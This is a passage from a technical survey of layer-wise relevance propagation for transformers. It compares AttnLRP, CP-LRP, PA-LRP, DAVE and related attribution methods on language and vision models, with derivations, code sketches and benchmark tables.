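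### Adding a constant to every match

Adding 1 to both matches in the example changes neither the attention weights nor the output, but it changes the relevance, as it does under Gradient × Input:

| Matches | Relevance of first match | Relevance of second match | Sum | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0986 and 0 | 0.515 | 0 | 0.515 | 0.860 |
| 2.0986 and 1 | 0.984 | −0.469 | 0.515 | 0.860 |
| 101.0986 and 100 | 47.4 | −46.9 | 0.515 | 0.860 |

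The rule multiplies each bracket by the match itself, so it measures the match from zero. Zero has no special meaning for the softmax, so the split between the two matches is partly arbitrary. The last row is extreme, but it shows that the rule sets no upper limit on the scores. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found the same weakness at a network's input, where a constant shift can change the heatmaps of Gradient × Input even if the output stays the same.

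The brackets always add up to zero, so the sum in the table doesn't change. The query therefore receives the same relevance in all three cases, and the shift affects only how relevance is divided among the keys. This makes AttnLRP more reliable for measuring how much a token contributed by directing attention than how much each key contributed by attracting it.

The source of the shift determines whether it affects the final heatmap. If the model adds the same bias to every key, that bias absorbs the extra relevance one layer further down, and the tokens' scores stay the same. If the shift comes from a component that all the token vectors share, the extra relevance goes to the tokens. You et al. raise a related objection to the uniform rule, based on implementation invariance.

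### Saturated attention

The slopes of the softmax are nearly zero when one weight is close to 1. If the matches are 10 and 0, the first weight is about 0.99995 and the head outputs almost exactly 4. The weights receive a relevance of 2, but only about 0.001 of this reaches the matches.

The query matters a great deal here, because without it both matches would be zero and the output would fall to 1.5. The slopes don't reflect this, since slightly changing a match of 10 has almost no effect. So AttnLRP gives the query hardly any credit when attention is most concentrated, although crediting queries was a main reason for propagating relevance through the softmax. You et al. describe a similar error when matches are large and close together, because removing one input can then change the weights much more than the slopes suggest.

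Some relevance always gets through attention because the values still receive half of it. A softmax on its own has no such second path. The most common case is the final layer, which turns a model's scores (logits) into probabilities. If the model gives one answer a probability close to 1, explaining that probability gives relevances near zero. Achtibat and colleagues removed this layer in their experiments and explained the logits. To explain probabilities instead, they suggest dividing the logits by a temperature greater than 1, which makes the probabilities more even, but they didn't test how well this works. The example in the *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* of LXT, their software library, uses a temperature of 2.

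### Queries and keys

A match is another sum of products, $m_{ij} = \sum_r q_{jr} k_{ir}/\sqrt{d}$, so the rule for weights and values applies again:

$$R(q_{jr}) = \sum_i \frac{q_{jr}\, k_{ir}/\sqrt{d}}{2\, m_{ij} + \varepsilon}\, R(m_{ij}) , \qquad R(k_{ir}) = \sum_j \frac{q_{jr}\, k_{ir}/\sqrt{d}}{2\, m_{ij} + \varepsilon}\, R(m_{ij}) .$$

Suppose the first match of 1.0986 is the sum of 1.5 and −0.4014. Its relevance of 0.515 then divides into 0.703 and −0.188. Half of each part goes to the query and half to the key, so both receive about 0.257 in total. The ε-rule then carries the relevance of the queries, keys and values back through the linear layers that produced them to the token vectors.

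The whole head compares with the other methods as follows:

| Method | Values | Queries | Keys | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 2.75 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 4.81 |
| CP-LRP | 2.75 | 0 | 0 | 2.75 |
| AttnLRP | 1.375 | 0.257 | 0.257 | 1.89 |

Within a head, AttnLRP is Gradient × Input with a correction for double counting. It assigns the values half the relevance that Gradient × Input does, and the queries and keys a quarter, because relevance passes through two products to reach them.

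### Normalisation, gates and expert routing

For normalisation layers, AttnLRP uses the identity rule, in which each input receives exactly the relevance of its own output. Ali and colleagues had reached the same result by freezing the normalisation factor, and Achtibat and colleagues derive it from a Taylor expansion. They write the layer as $f_j(x) = x_j / g(x)$, where $g$ is the standard deviation or root mean square. Its slopes are

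$$\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{g(x)^2}\Big( \delta_{ij}\, g(x) - x_j\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} \Big) .$$

With zero as the reference point, $x_j$ is zero and the second term disappears, so each output depends only on its own input and a constant. That input also receives the constant's relevance because it is the only input left, which makes $R(x_i) = R(f_i)$. In LayerNorm, the ε-rule handles the subtraction of the mean.

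The derivation gives a reason for assigning relevance to one input, but it is weak because the expansion approximates the layer poorly. At zero, $g$ is only $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or 0.001 with the usual setting, so the slope is 1,000. For the vector (3, 1) under RMSNorm, the first-order term for the first output is 3,000, while the output is 1.34, and the constant has to make up the difference. The better argument for the rule is practical, because with an expansion at the actual input, the constant would absorb nearly all the relevance.

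Many language models have further products outside attention. In Llama 2, each feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 x) \odot W_2 x ,$$

in which one set of neurons acts as a gate for another. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two factors and passes it through the SiLU activation unchanged.

Mixtral 8x7b is a mixture-of-experts model. It has eight feed-forward networks (experts) in each block, and a small routing layer selects two of them for each token. The block's output is a weighted sum of what the selected experts compute, with weights from a softmax:

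$$\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_g x)\big)_i\; \mathrm{FFN}_i(x) .$$

A mixture-of-experts layer has the same form as attention, with experts in place of values, so the same rules apply. Half of the relevance goes to the experts' outputs and the other half to the routing weights, then through the softmax to the routing layer. Unselected experts have a weight of zero and receive no relevance. The explanation therefore covers how the model weighted the chosen experts, but not why it rejected the others.

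### Tests on language models

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP and other methods on three language models. For Llama 2-7b, they used a perturbation test on film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia articles. To classify the sentiment of the reviews, they trained a single linear layer on top of the unchanged model, which reached 93% accuracy. On Wikipedia, they explained the model's prediction of the next word after up to 512 tokens. The test replaced token embeddings with zeros, once starting from the most relevant token and once from the least relevant. The score is the area between the two resulting curves, which here is the average difference in the explained logit.

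For Mixtral and Flan-T5-XL, they used SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages in which the position of the correct answer is known. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly. The main score is the fraction of questions for which the most relevant token lies inside the answer. A second score, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of tokens that have positive relevance and belong to the answer, divided by the number that meet at least one of these conditions. It falls if tokens outside the answer also have positive relevance.

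| Method | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD (IoU) | Flan-T5, SQuAD (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |
| Gradient × Input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
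| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

AtMan suppresses the attention scores of one token at a time and records how the output changes. Gradient-weighted rollout is the later method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, whose work preceded that of Achtibat and colleagues.

AttnLRP has the best main score in every column, though it ties with gradient-weighted rollout on Flan-T5. The differences on Llama 2 are far larger than the standard errors, which are about 0.05 on IMDB and 0.13 on Wikipedia. Most of the gain over CP-LRP comes from the tokens ranked most relevant. When the test started with an empty Wikipedia text and restored the most relevant tokens first, the average logit was 9.08 with AttnLRP and 6.43 with CP-LRP. When it restored the least relevant tokens first, the averages were close, at −1.85 and −1.42 respectively.

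The SQuAD scores are harder to interpret because they rest on the assumption that the model relied only on the answer itself, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge isn't entirely accurate. When asked which country Normandy is in, Mixtral answered "France". AttnLRP gave the most relevance to "France" in the passage, and CP-LRP to "Normandy". The test counts CP-LRP's explanation as wrong, but the model could hardly have found the answer without the word "Normandy". Other examples favour AttnLRP more clearly. For the answer "Ibn Sina", AttnLRP's heatmap marked the whole name, while CP-LRP's looked like noise. In the passage about Mount Everest, CP-LRP concentrated relevance on the marker that opens the text.

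The comparison also tests more than the treatment of attention. Ali and colleagues had not discussed gated feed-forward layers or expert routing, so Achtibat and colleagues had to extend CP-LRP to them. They treated the gates and routing weights as constants, by analogy with attention weights. They then replaced the CP-LRP rules with their own, one type of layer at a time:

| Layers with AttnLRP rules | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD (IoU) |
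|---|---|---|---|
| None (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 (0.53) |
| Attention and gated layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 (0.57) |
| Attention, gated layers and routing | – | – | 0.96 (0.72) |

The attention rules account for about half of the improvement on Llama 2 and somewhat less than half on Mixtral. The rest comes from no longer freezing the gates and routing weights. This agrees with MambaLRP, where freezing the gate also worked badly and an equal split worked well. Flan-T5, as Achtibat and colleagues describe it, has neither gated layers of this kind nor routing, and AttnLRP and CP-LRP perform nearly equally on it. The results are good evidence for the full set of AttnLRP rules in these models, but the evidence for sending relevance through the attention weights is weaker and varies by model. It would have been useful to also test a version of CP-LRP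 that freezes the attention weights but uses AttnLRP's rules for gates and routing.

AttnLRP can also assign relevance to the neurons that compute queries and keys, which always receive zero relevance under CP-LRP. Image transformers also need the γ-rule, because the ε-rule gives noisy heatmaps for these models.

### Time and memory

AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. Methods that perturb one token at a time need a forward pass for each token.

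Memory is the main limitation, because the backward pass uses the activations of every layer and a large model has many to store. Gradient checkpointing reduces the problem by storing only some activations and recomputing the others when the backward pass reaches them. This takes a second forward pass, but memory use then grows only with the square root of the number of layers. Perturbation methods don't need to store activations.

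Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with a perturbation method on a machine with four graphics cards and 160 GB of graphics memory in total. The perturbation method could explain the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 at its full context of 4,096 tokens, but AttnLRP ran out of memory on longer texts, even with checkpointing. AttnLRP is much faster for models that fit in memory, but users with limited hardware may have to use perturbation for the largest models.

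### Implementation by modified gradients

Achtibat and colleagues released their rules as a library called LXT. Its original version replaces a model's operations with ones that compute the same outputs but pass relevance backward instead of gradients. This requires many changes to the model's code. Even the addition in a residual connection needs a replacement, because the gradient of a sum isn't the relevance of its terms.

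Arras and colleagues showed that AttnLRP, like CP-LRP, needs no separate backward pass, because Gradient × Input on a slightly modified model gives the same result. To implement the uniform rule, they halve the gradient of each product, as MambaLRP does for its gate.

The softmax needs no change at all. If $R(p_j) = p_j\, \partial f/\partial p_j$, then the chain rule gives

$$m_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_i} = \sum_j m_i\, \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial m_i}\, \frac{R(p_j)}{p_j} ,$$

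which is the sum from which the softmax rule came. In simplified code, with a function `halve` that halves the gradient and leaves the value alone, the changes are:

```
# attention head
m = halve(match(q, k))
p = softmax(m)
y = halve(sum(p * v))

# gated feed-forward layer
a = W1(x)
gate = a * detach(silu(a) / a)
h = halve(gate * W2(x))

# RMSNorm
y = x / detach(sqrt(mean(x**2) + eps))
```

In the attention head, AttnLRP differs from CP-LRP only in that it halves two gradients where CP-LRP detaches the attention weights. Residual connections and other linear operations stay as they are.

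Arras and colleagues timed both implementations of AttnLRP on 1,000 sentences with two types of graphics card. The implementation that modifies gradients was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the other on BERT and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters.

LXT has since adopted this approach, and its developers no longer maintain the original version. The new version also works with fused attention, a fast implementation that never stores the table of attention weights. With fused attention, the user gets the same effect by halving the gradients of the queries, the keys and the head's output.

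According to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, the LXT library supports Llama, Gemma 3, Qwen, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, but relevance in Qwen 3 is skewed towards the first token. According to the same source, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

Most of GPT-2's logits are negative, which can reverse the signs in a heatmap, especially for short prompts. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the model's probabilities, so a logit's sign means little. LXT's *Quickstart* recommends explaining the difference between the chosen logit and, roughly, the average of all the logits. Adding a constant barely changes this difference. The developers found that this approach works well but have no benchmark results for it.

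In an example from the same guide, the explanation is more informative than the prediction. A BERT model trained to judge grammar wrongly accepts a sentence containing "they has lots of parameters". AttnLRP gives "has" negative relevance for the "acceptable" class, so the faulty verb counted against the sentence, but other words outweighed it.

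## Positional encodings and vision transformers

CP-LRP and AttnLRP propagate relevance back to the vectors that represent the tokens, but these vectors also depend on each token's position. Without a mask that hides later tokens, attention ignores order, so a transformer with no positional information would compute the same word vectors for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Models therefore include a positional encoding, and a heatmap of the tokens alone leaves out any relevance that belongs to the encoding.

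### How transformers encode position

The simplest positional encodings add a vector $P_i$ for position $i$ to the token embedding $E_i$, so the first block receives $z_i = E_i + P_i$. Learned encodings get these vectors from training. Sinusoidal encodings use fixed sines and cosines of the position, with a different frequency for each pair of vector entries.

Rotary encodings, which Llama and many other language models use, are applied in every attention layer rather than added to the embeddings. Each layer splits the queries and keys into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between their tokens. If both are (1, 0) before the rotation and the angle grows by 30° per position, their dot product is 0.87 for neighbouring tokens, 0.5 for tokens two positions apart and 0 for tokens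 three apart, wherever they occur in the text.

### Relevance that reaches an added encoding

When relevance arrives at $z_i$, the ε-rule divides it between the token and its position, separately for each entry of the vector:

$$R(E_i) = \frac{E_i}{E_i + P_i + \varepsilon}\, R(z_i) , \qquad R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{E_i + P_i + \varepsilon}\, R(z_i) .$$

For example, suppose the token's embedding is (3, −1), the position vector is (1, 2), and the two entries of their sum, (4, 1), have relevances of 2 and 1.

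| | First entry | Second entry | Sum | Sum of positive parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Position | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A heatmap of the token embeddings shows only 0.5 of the 3 units of relevance. The position vector is the same for every input, so it acts like a bias and keeps its share of the relevance. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) measured this share in three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer. The positions held 17% of the relevance in the tiny model, 22% in the small one and 9% in the base one.

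For text, we can easily avoid the loss by stopping the backward pass at $z_i$ and reporting a combined relevance of 3 for the token and its position. For images, the relevance usually has to continue to the pixels, but the position's share doesn't correspond to any pixels.

### PA-LRP

Bakish and colleagues propose PA-LRP, a method that treats each input as a token embedding paired with its positional encodings. Additive encodings contribute one vector per token and follow the rule above. Rotary encodings contribute one rotation matrix per token at each layer, and PA-LRP collects each layer's positional relevance separately.

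For the rotary rule, write $\Theta_i$ for the rotation matrix at position $i$ in one layer, and $\tilde{q}_i = \Theta_i q_i$ and $\tilde{k}_i = \Theta_i k_i$ for the rotated query and key. AttnLRP supplies the relevance of the rotated vectors. PA-LRP then treats each rotation as a product of two factors and gives half to the matrix:

$$R(\Theta_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde{q}_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde{k}_i) .$$

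In the example head from the previous section, the queries and keys each received about 0.257. The positions would receive half of this combined relevance, also about 0.257, and the queries and keys before rotation would share the rest.

Unlike added encodings, rotary encodings lose no relevance under the ordinary rules. For a given position, the rotation is a fixed linear map, so the ε-rule conserves the relevance that passes through it. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes rotary encodings as linear maps and assigns no relevance to positions. PA-LRP's equal split is also hard to justify at the start of a text. If the count starts at 0, the first token's angle is zero and the rotation changes nothing, yet the position still receives half of the relevance. The Shapley argument for equal splits compares the rotation matrix with a matrix of zeros, which would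 erase the query, but the natural comparison is with no rotation.

Bakish and colleagues support their approach with a two-token model in which, they argue, only position matters. The model uses ALiBi, which adds a term to the attention score based on the distance between tokens. Its query, key and value weights are all zero, so every value equals the same bias. Existing rules give both tokens zero relevance, which Bakish and colleagues call unfaithful. But their calculation leaves out the softmax. With it, the attention weights would add up to 1 and the output would equal the bias regardless of position, so zero relevance would be correct.

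### Keeping only the positive parts

The last step of PA-LRP adds up each token's relevance over all entries $d$ and layers $b$, but counts only the positive values:

$$R_i = \sum_d R(E_{i,d})^+ + \sum_b \sum_d R\big(P^{(b)}_{i,d}\big)^+ .$$

This step is meant to stop negative relevance in the final layers from cancelling positional relevance found elsewhere, but it breaks conservation. In the worked example, the token and its position would together receive 4 units, although only 3 arrived. The proof that PA-LRP conserves relevance covers only the signed values before this step. It also assumes that the rules for the rest of the model conserve relevance, whereas AttnLRP's softmax rule absorbs some of it. The final scores can rank tokens, but they are no longer shares of the output and cannot show that a token counts against the prediction.

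Bakish and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2-7b, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Like Ali and colleagues, they restored tokens in one test and removed them in another. In both tests they recorded the area under the prediction curve (higher is better) and the squared change in the output (lower is better).

| Method | Restoring, area | Restoring, error | Removing, area | Removing, error |
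|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
| Positions only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| PA-LRP | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| PA-LRP without separate positive sums per layer | 0.759 | 7.124 | 0.758 | 7.158 |

The full method is the best on all four measures. But without the separate positive sums, it does worse than AttnLRP on three of them, so positional relevance alone doesn't explain the gain. Applying the positive-only sum to plain AttnLRP would help separate the two effects.

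The results for positions only are surprisingly good, and Bakish and colleagues take them as evidence of an important signal that earlier methods missed. But they may have another explanation, because the rotary rule computes a position's relevance entirely from the relevance of the rotated query and key. The "positions only" score therefore measures how much a token took part in directing attention, which may well be useful for ranking tokens but isn't specific to position.

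The paper reports a 51% reduction in restoring error on the much smaller Tiny-LLaMA, but this is for the positions-only variant (from 8.065 to 3.918). The full method reduced the error by 39%. In the removal test, its error was slightly higher than AttnLRP's, at 4.082 against 4.030. Gains were smaller on Llama 3-8B, which was tested without fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, the restoring area rose from 0.365 to 0.377 and the error fell from 66.4 to 61.3. On next-word prediction, the area rose only from 0.559 to 0.562.

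Removing the least relevant parts of an image first left DeiT's accuracy higher with PA-LRP than with AttnLRP, by about 3 points in the base and small models and 6 in the tiny one. When the most relevant parts were removed first, PA-LRP did worse in three of six comparisons. PA-LRP also separated objects from the background slightly better, raising the overlap with the true outline from 50.1% to 51.4% in the base model.

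The positions-only heatmaps for DeiT cover whole animals, while AttnLRP's heatmaps highlight a few patches. Bakish and colleagues suggest that positional relevance captures structure and broader regions. But $P_i$ is identical for every image, so anything these maps show about a particular snake or shark must come from the other factor in the rule, $R(z_i)/z_i$. This factor is the gradient of the modified model, and a map of it can outline an object even if position has no special role.

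### Noise in image transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and a linear layer turns each patch into a token. The attention rules apply unchanged, but the heatmaps are noisy when the linear layers use the ε-rule. This happens for the same reason as in convolutional networks, where the ε-rule passes the gradient's noise on to the heatmap. Freezing or halving parts of the attention layers doesn't remove the near-cancellations in the linear layers between them.

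Language models are deep too, yet Achtibat and colleagues found their heatmaps sparse, with no visible noise. They hypothesize that the discrete nature of text makes these models more robust. It may also help that they sum relevance over each token's embedding for text, which averages out some of the noise, whereas for images they compute it for individual pixels.

The γ-rule reduces the noise here too. Achtibat and colleagues use γ = 0.25 in the convolution that reads the patches and γ = 0.05 in the linear layers outside attention. They keep the ε-rule in the linear layers that produce queries, keys and values, and in the linear layer that follows attention. These small values of γ have a large effect where contributions nearly cancel. In the earlier example with contributions of 6 and −5.9, the shares shrink from 60 and −59 to 15.75 and −14.75 with γ = 0.05, and to 4.69 and −3.69 with γ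 = 0.25.

Achtibat and colleagues measured the benefit on 3,200 ImageNet photographs with three vision transformers. The smallest is ViT-B-16. The final number in each model's name is the patch width in pixels. The score is the area between the two perturbation curves.

| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
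| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by hiding random combinations of image regions, and here it used about 100 regions and 2,000 combinations per image. On ViT-B-16 it clearly beats CP-LRP with the ε-rule, but loses to both methods when they use the γ-rule. Its coarse regions are a disadvantage in a test that removes individual pixels.

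The rule for the linear layers matters far more in these models than the rule for attention. On ViT-B-16, changing the linear rule from ε to γ adds 3.53 points, and then sending relevance through the attention weights adds 0.13. On the larger models, changing the linear rule adds about 2 points and changing the attention rule adds at most 0.2. Achtibat and colleagues similarly recommend skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, when speed matters. Their best results in vision transformers required a softmax rule that keeps only positive contributions and takes more computation.

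The improvement depends on tuning. Achtibat and colleagues searched for the rules and γ values that gave the best perturbation score, which is also the measure used in the table. The same values worked best for CP-LRP and AttnLRP, but they warn that other models may need different ones.

### Averaging over altered images

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) addresses the noise by averaging rather than by changing the linear rule. It writes each layer as an input-dependent matrix times its input, $L(x)\,x$. The derivative is the matrix itself plus a term for how the matrix changes with the input, and DAVE drops the second term. For example, the SiLU activation has a slope of 0.93 at an input of 1. DAVE keeps the 0.73 that comes from the factor $\sigma(x)$ and drops the 0.20 that comes from the change in that factor.

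DAVE drops the second part throughout the network by detaching the attention weights, normalisation factors and activation gates, so it starts from much the same calculation as CP-LRP with the ε-rule. It repeats this calculation on 50 copies of the image altered by random flips, rotations of up to 20°, small shifts and added noise. It then reverses the flips, rotations and shifts in the resulting maps, averages the maps and multiplies the average by the original image. The averaging suppresses patterns that stay fixed to the patch grid when the object moves.

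One test uses a grid of four photographs, like the CLIP test described earlier, and measures the percentage of positive relevance that falls on the photograph of the explained class.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 55.0 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

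DAVE also placed the most relevance inside the boxes people drew around objects, except on ViT-B, where the method of Chefer and colleagues scored higher (80.8% against 78.6%). When Wróbel and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first, the class probability stayed high longest with DAVE.

The comparison probably understates AttnLRP's performance, because Wróbel and colleagues ran the baselines with their default settings and the γ-rule needs tuning for each model. It also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from averaging, which one could also apply to AttnLRP's maps. Averaging requires DAVE to run 50 forward and backward passes, while LRP needs one.

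*LibraGrad* (2024) attributes the poor heatmaps of vision transformers to an unbalanced flow of gradients. It corrects this by pruning and scaling backward paths, which is broadly the same as detaching and halving. With the correction, a general-purpose gradient method outperformed methods designed for transformers.

### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes LRP as a game between two players who trace paths from the output down to the input. At each neuron, the current player either stops or moves to a neuron in the layer below, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. The relevance of an input is the total weight of the paths that reach it on one player's turn minus the total weight of those that reach it on the other's. In ReLU networks, one version of the game reproduces the gradient exactly and another reproduces the αβ-rule. For transformers,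 the game holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does.

The game adds new ways to adjust the rules. A temperature controls how strongly the players prefer the largest contributions. A temperature of 1 corresponds to the αβ-rule, and lower temperatures concentrate relevance on fewer paths. A second setting makes the players avoid parts of the attention layer that respond strongly to noise in the input.

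All methods were tuned on 50 photographs and tested on 565 others with ViT-B-16. Localisation measures how much of the relevance falls inside the object's outline. The last column gives the average output score as the most relevant 20% of pixels are removed, so lower is better.

| Method | Localisation | Score during removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| LRP with the γ-rule | 0.644 | 6.64 |
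| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Game, temperature 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| Game, tuned for localisation | 0.711 | 7.48 |

The tuned game locates objects better than the other methods, including DAVE, but AttnLRP and the γ-rule find pixels that matter more to the network. If a model uses the background, a heatmap that concentrates on the object will hide this. LRP with the γ-rule and AttnLRP localise equally well, which fits Achtibat and colleagues' finding that the attention rule makes little difference in this model. Averaging over 50 altered images, as DAVE does, raised localisation only from 0.509 to 0.520 at temperature 1.

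They then replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the heatmaps depend on what the network has learned. At temperature 1, the heatmaps of the trained and the fully random network still had a rank correlation of 0.45, the highest of all the methods tested. But the distribution of paths differed between these two networks about as much as it does between unrelated random networks. Two quite different calculations can therefore produce similar heatmaps.

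### Transformers with several resolutions

Many newer vision transformers merge neighbouring patches between blocks or restrict attention to small windows. Nishankar and colleagues extend LRP to these models by sorting their operations into four types: linear maps, products of computed values, normalisation or gates, and rearrangements. Merging four patches, for example, joins their vectors into one long vector, which is a rearrangement, and then applies a linear layer. Each type has one rule, so a new model needs a new derivation only if it contains a new type of operation. Their method, HiLRP, uses the γ-rule with γ = 0.25 in most linear layers and treats attention weights as constants.

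Nishankar and colleagues chose constant weights because AttnLRP's softmax rule retained only 29% of the relevance in their test, compared with 82% for CP-LRP. They conclude that AttnLRP doesn't divide the score properly, though they found it located objects better on ViT-B. The low percentage is a weaker objection to AttnLRP if Achtibat and colleagues are right that the softmax has a hidden bias to which the missing relevance belongs.

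On EfficientViT, which replaces the softmax with an operation that needs less computation, the pixel HiLRP ranked most relevant lay inside the object in 97% of cases, compared with 55% for competing methods. But Nishankar and colleagues themselves show that such a score can mean little, because on photographs with large, central objects, a fixed blob in the middle of the image scores nearly perfectly without using the model.

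The same test can also miss a serious software error. If a single normalisation layer runs without its rule, the relevance passing through it sums to zero, and no error message appears. The test can miss this because the heatmap still has a most relevant pixel, often on the object. Nishankar and colleagues therefore make their program stop if any normalisation layer runs without its rule, and they compare the total relevance with the output score at every stage.

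## How the transformer rules compare under independent tests

AttnLRP beat CP-LRP in its developers' own tests. Two studies from 2025 tested the methods in other ways, with differing results. In one, AttnLRP was better than CP-LRP on four of six models at finding the word that determines a verb's form. In the other, CP-LRP's relevance scores better matched the effect of removing words.

The first study is not fully independent. It and AttnLRP both came from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, and Samek and Lapuschkin co-wrote both papers.

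### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues used subject-verb agreement to build a test with a known answer. For example, a language model that continues "The keys to the old cabinet" has to choose "are" over "is" because of the word "keys". They started from about 30,000 Wikipedia sentences that earlier researchers had collected. Each has one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number, like "cabinet", between the subject and the verb, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would fail. They located the subjects with a grammar parser and discarded unclear cases, which left nearly 29,000 sentences. GPT-2 and Llama read only the text before the verb, while BERT reads the whole sentence with the verb hidden.

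For each sentence in which the model preferred the right verb form, they explained the difference between the logits of the two forms. They then scored the heatmaps in four ways. Suppose the six words of the example have relevances of 0.1, 0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so that "cabinet" ranks first and "keys" second:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 accuracy | 1 if the subject is among the two most relevant tokens | 1 |
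| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the subject's rank | 0.5 |
| Relevance mass | subject's fraction of all positive relevance | 0.3 |
| Sign accuracy | fraction of tokens with the expected sign (positive only for the subject) | 0.5 |

The last measure was useless, because no method clearly beat random numbers on it and most did worse. Words other than the subject often have positive relevance, and Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure's assumption is wrong.

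The tests also included ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2023. Residual connections add up the outputs of all layers, so the final logit is a sum with one term for each attention layer and each feed-forward layer. ALTI-Logit divides the attention terms among the tokens, treating attention weights and normalisation factors as constants, as CP-LRP does. To account for the mixing of tokens in earlier layers, it multiplies together tables that estimate how much each token contributed to each position. It does not trace the feed-forward terms back to the input tokens, so if the attention layers contribute 3 to a logit of 5 and the feed-forward layers contribute 2, it divides only the 3 among the tokens.

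The table gives the mean reciprocal rank. "Gradient" is the size of the gradient at each token, without multiplying by the input.

| Model | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient | Gradient × Input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.705 | 0.637 | – | 0.718 | 0.316 | 0.149 |
| BERT-large | 0.580 | 0.521 | – | 0.551 | 0.249 | 0.149 |
| GPT2-small | 0.634 | 0.706 | 0.808 | 0.551 | 0.353 | 0.360 |
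| GPT2-XL | 0.658 | 0.754 | 0.852 | 0.546 | 0.408 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.814 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.764 | 0.622 | 0.557 | 0.311 | 0.413 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama but worse than both CP-LRP and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2. The ranking on GPT-2 depends partly on the measure, since CP-LRP has a slightly higher relevance mass than ALTI-Logit on both GPT-2 sizes. Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain the reversal, because the model families have mostly similar components.

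On the 1B Llama model, CP-LRP put the subject among its top two tokens in 69% of sentences. The mean reciprocal rank of 0.533 means the subject ranked first in at most 38%, so another token often outranked it. That token may be the marker that opens every Llama input. ALTI-Logit gave this marker high relevance in Arras and colleagues' heatmaps, and CP-LRP did the same in the Mount Everest passage described earlier. GPT-2 inputs normally have no opening marker, which could help both methods on that model. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and it would not account for AttnLRP doing worse on GPT-2 than on Llama.

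The test's results depend heavily on correct labels. Ferrando and colleagues ran a similar test but labeled the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even if it belonged to another verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT2-small in their version and 0.81 in the corrected one. The subject may also not be the only evidence for the verb's grammatical number. BERT also receives the words after the verb, and in "the women … are doctors" the last word is plural too.

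### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

You and colleagues, who had no part in developing either method, compared relevance with the leave-one-out score. This is the change in the model's output when one input is removed:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) .$$

The comparison used two BERT models for classifying film reviews, one for the short texts of SST and one for the longer texts of IMDB. The first test removed a token by masking it in the attention layers, then correlated the resulting scores with the relevances. This test is easy to understand and depends only on what the model computes. The second was an ordinary perturbation test that removed single tokens on SST and blocks of 16 on IMDB. "Area" is the area between the two perturbation curves.

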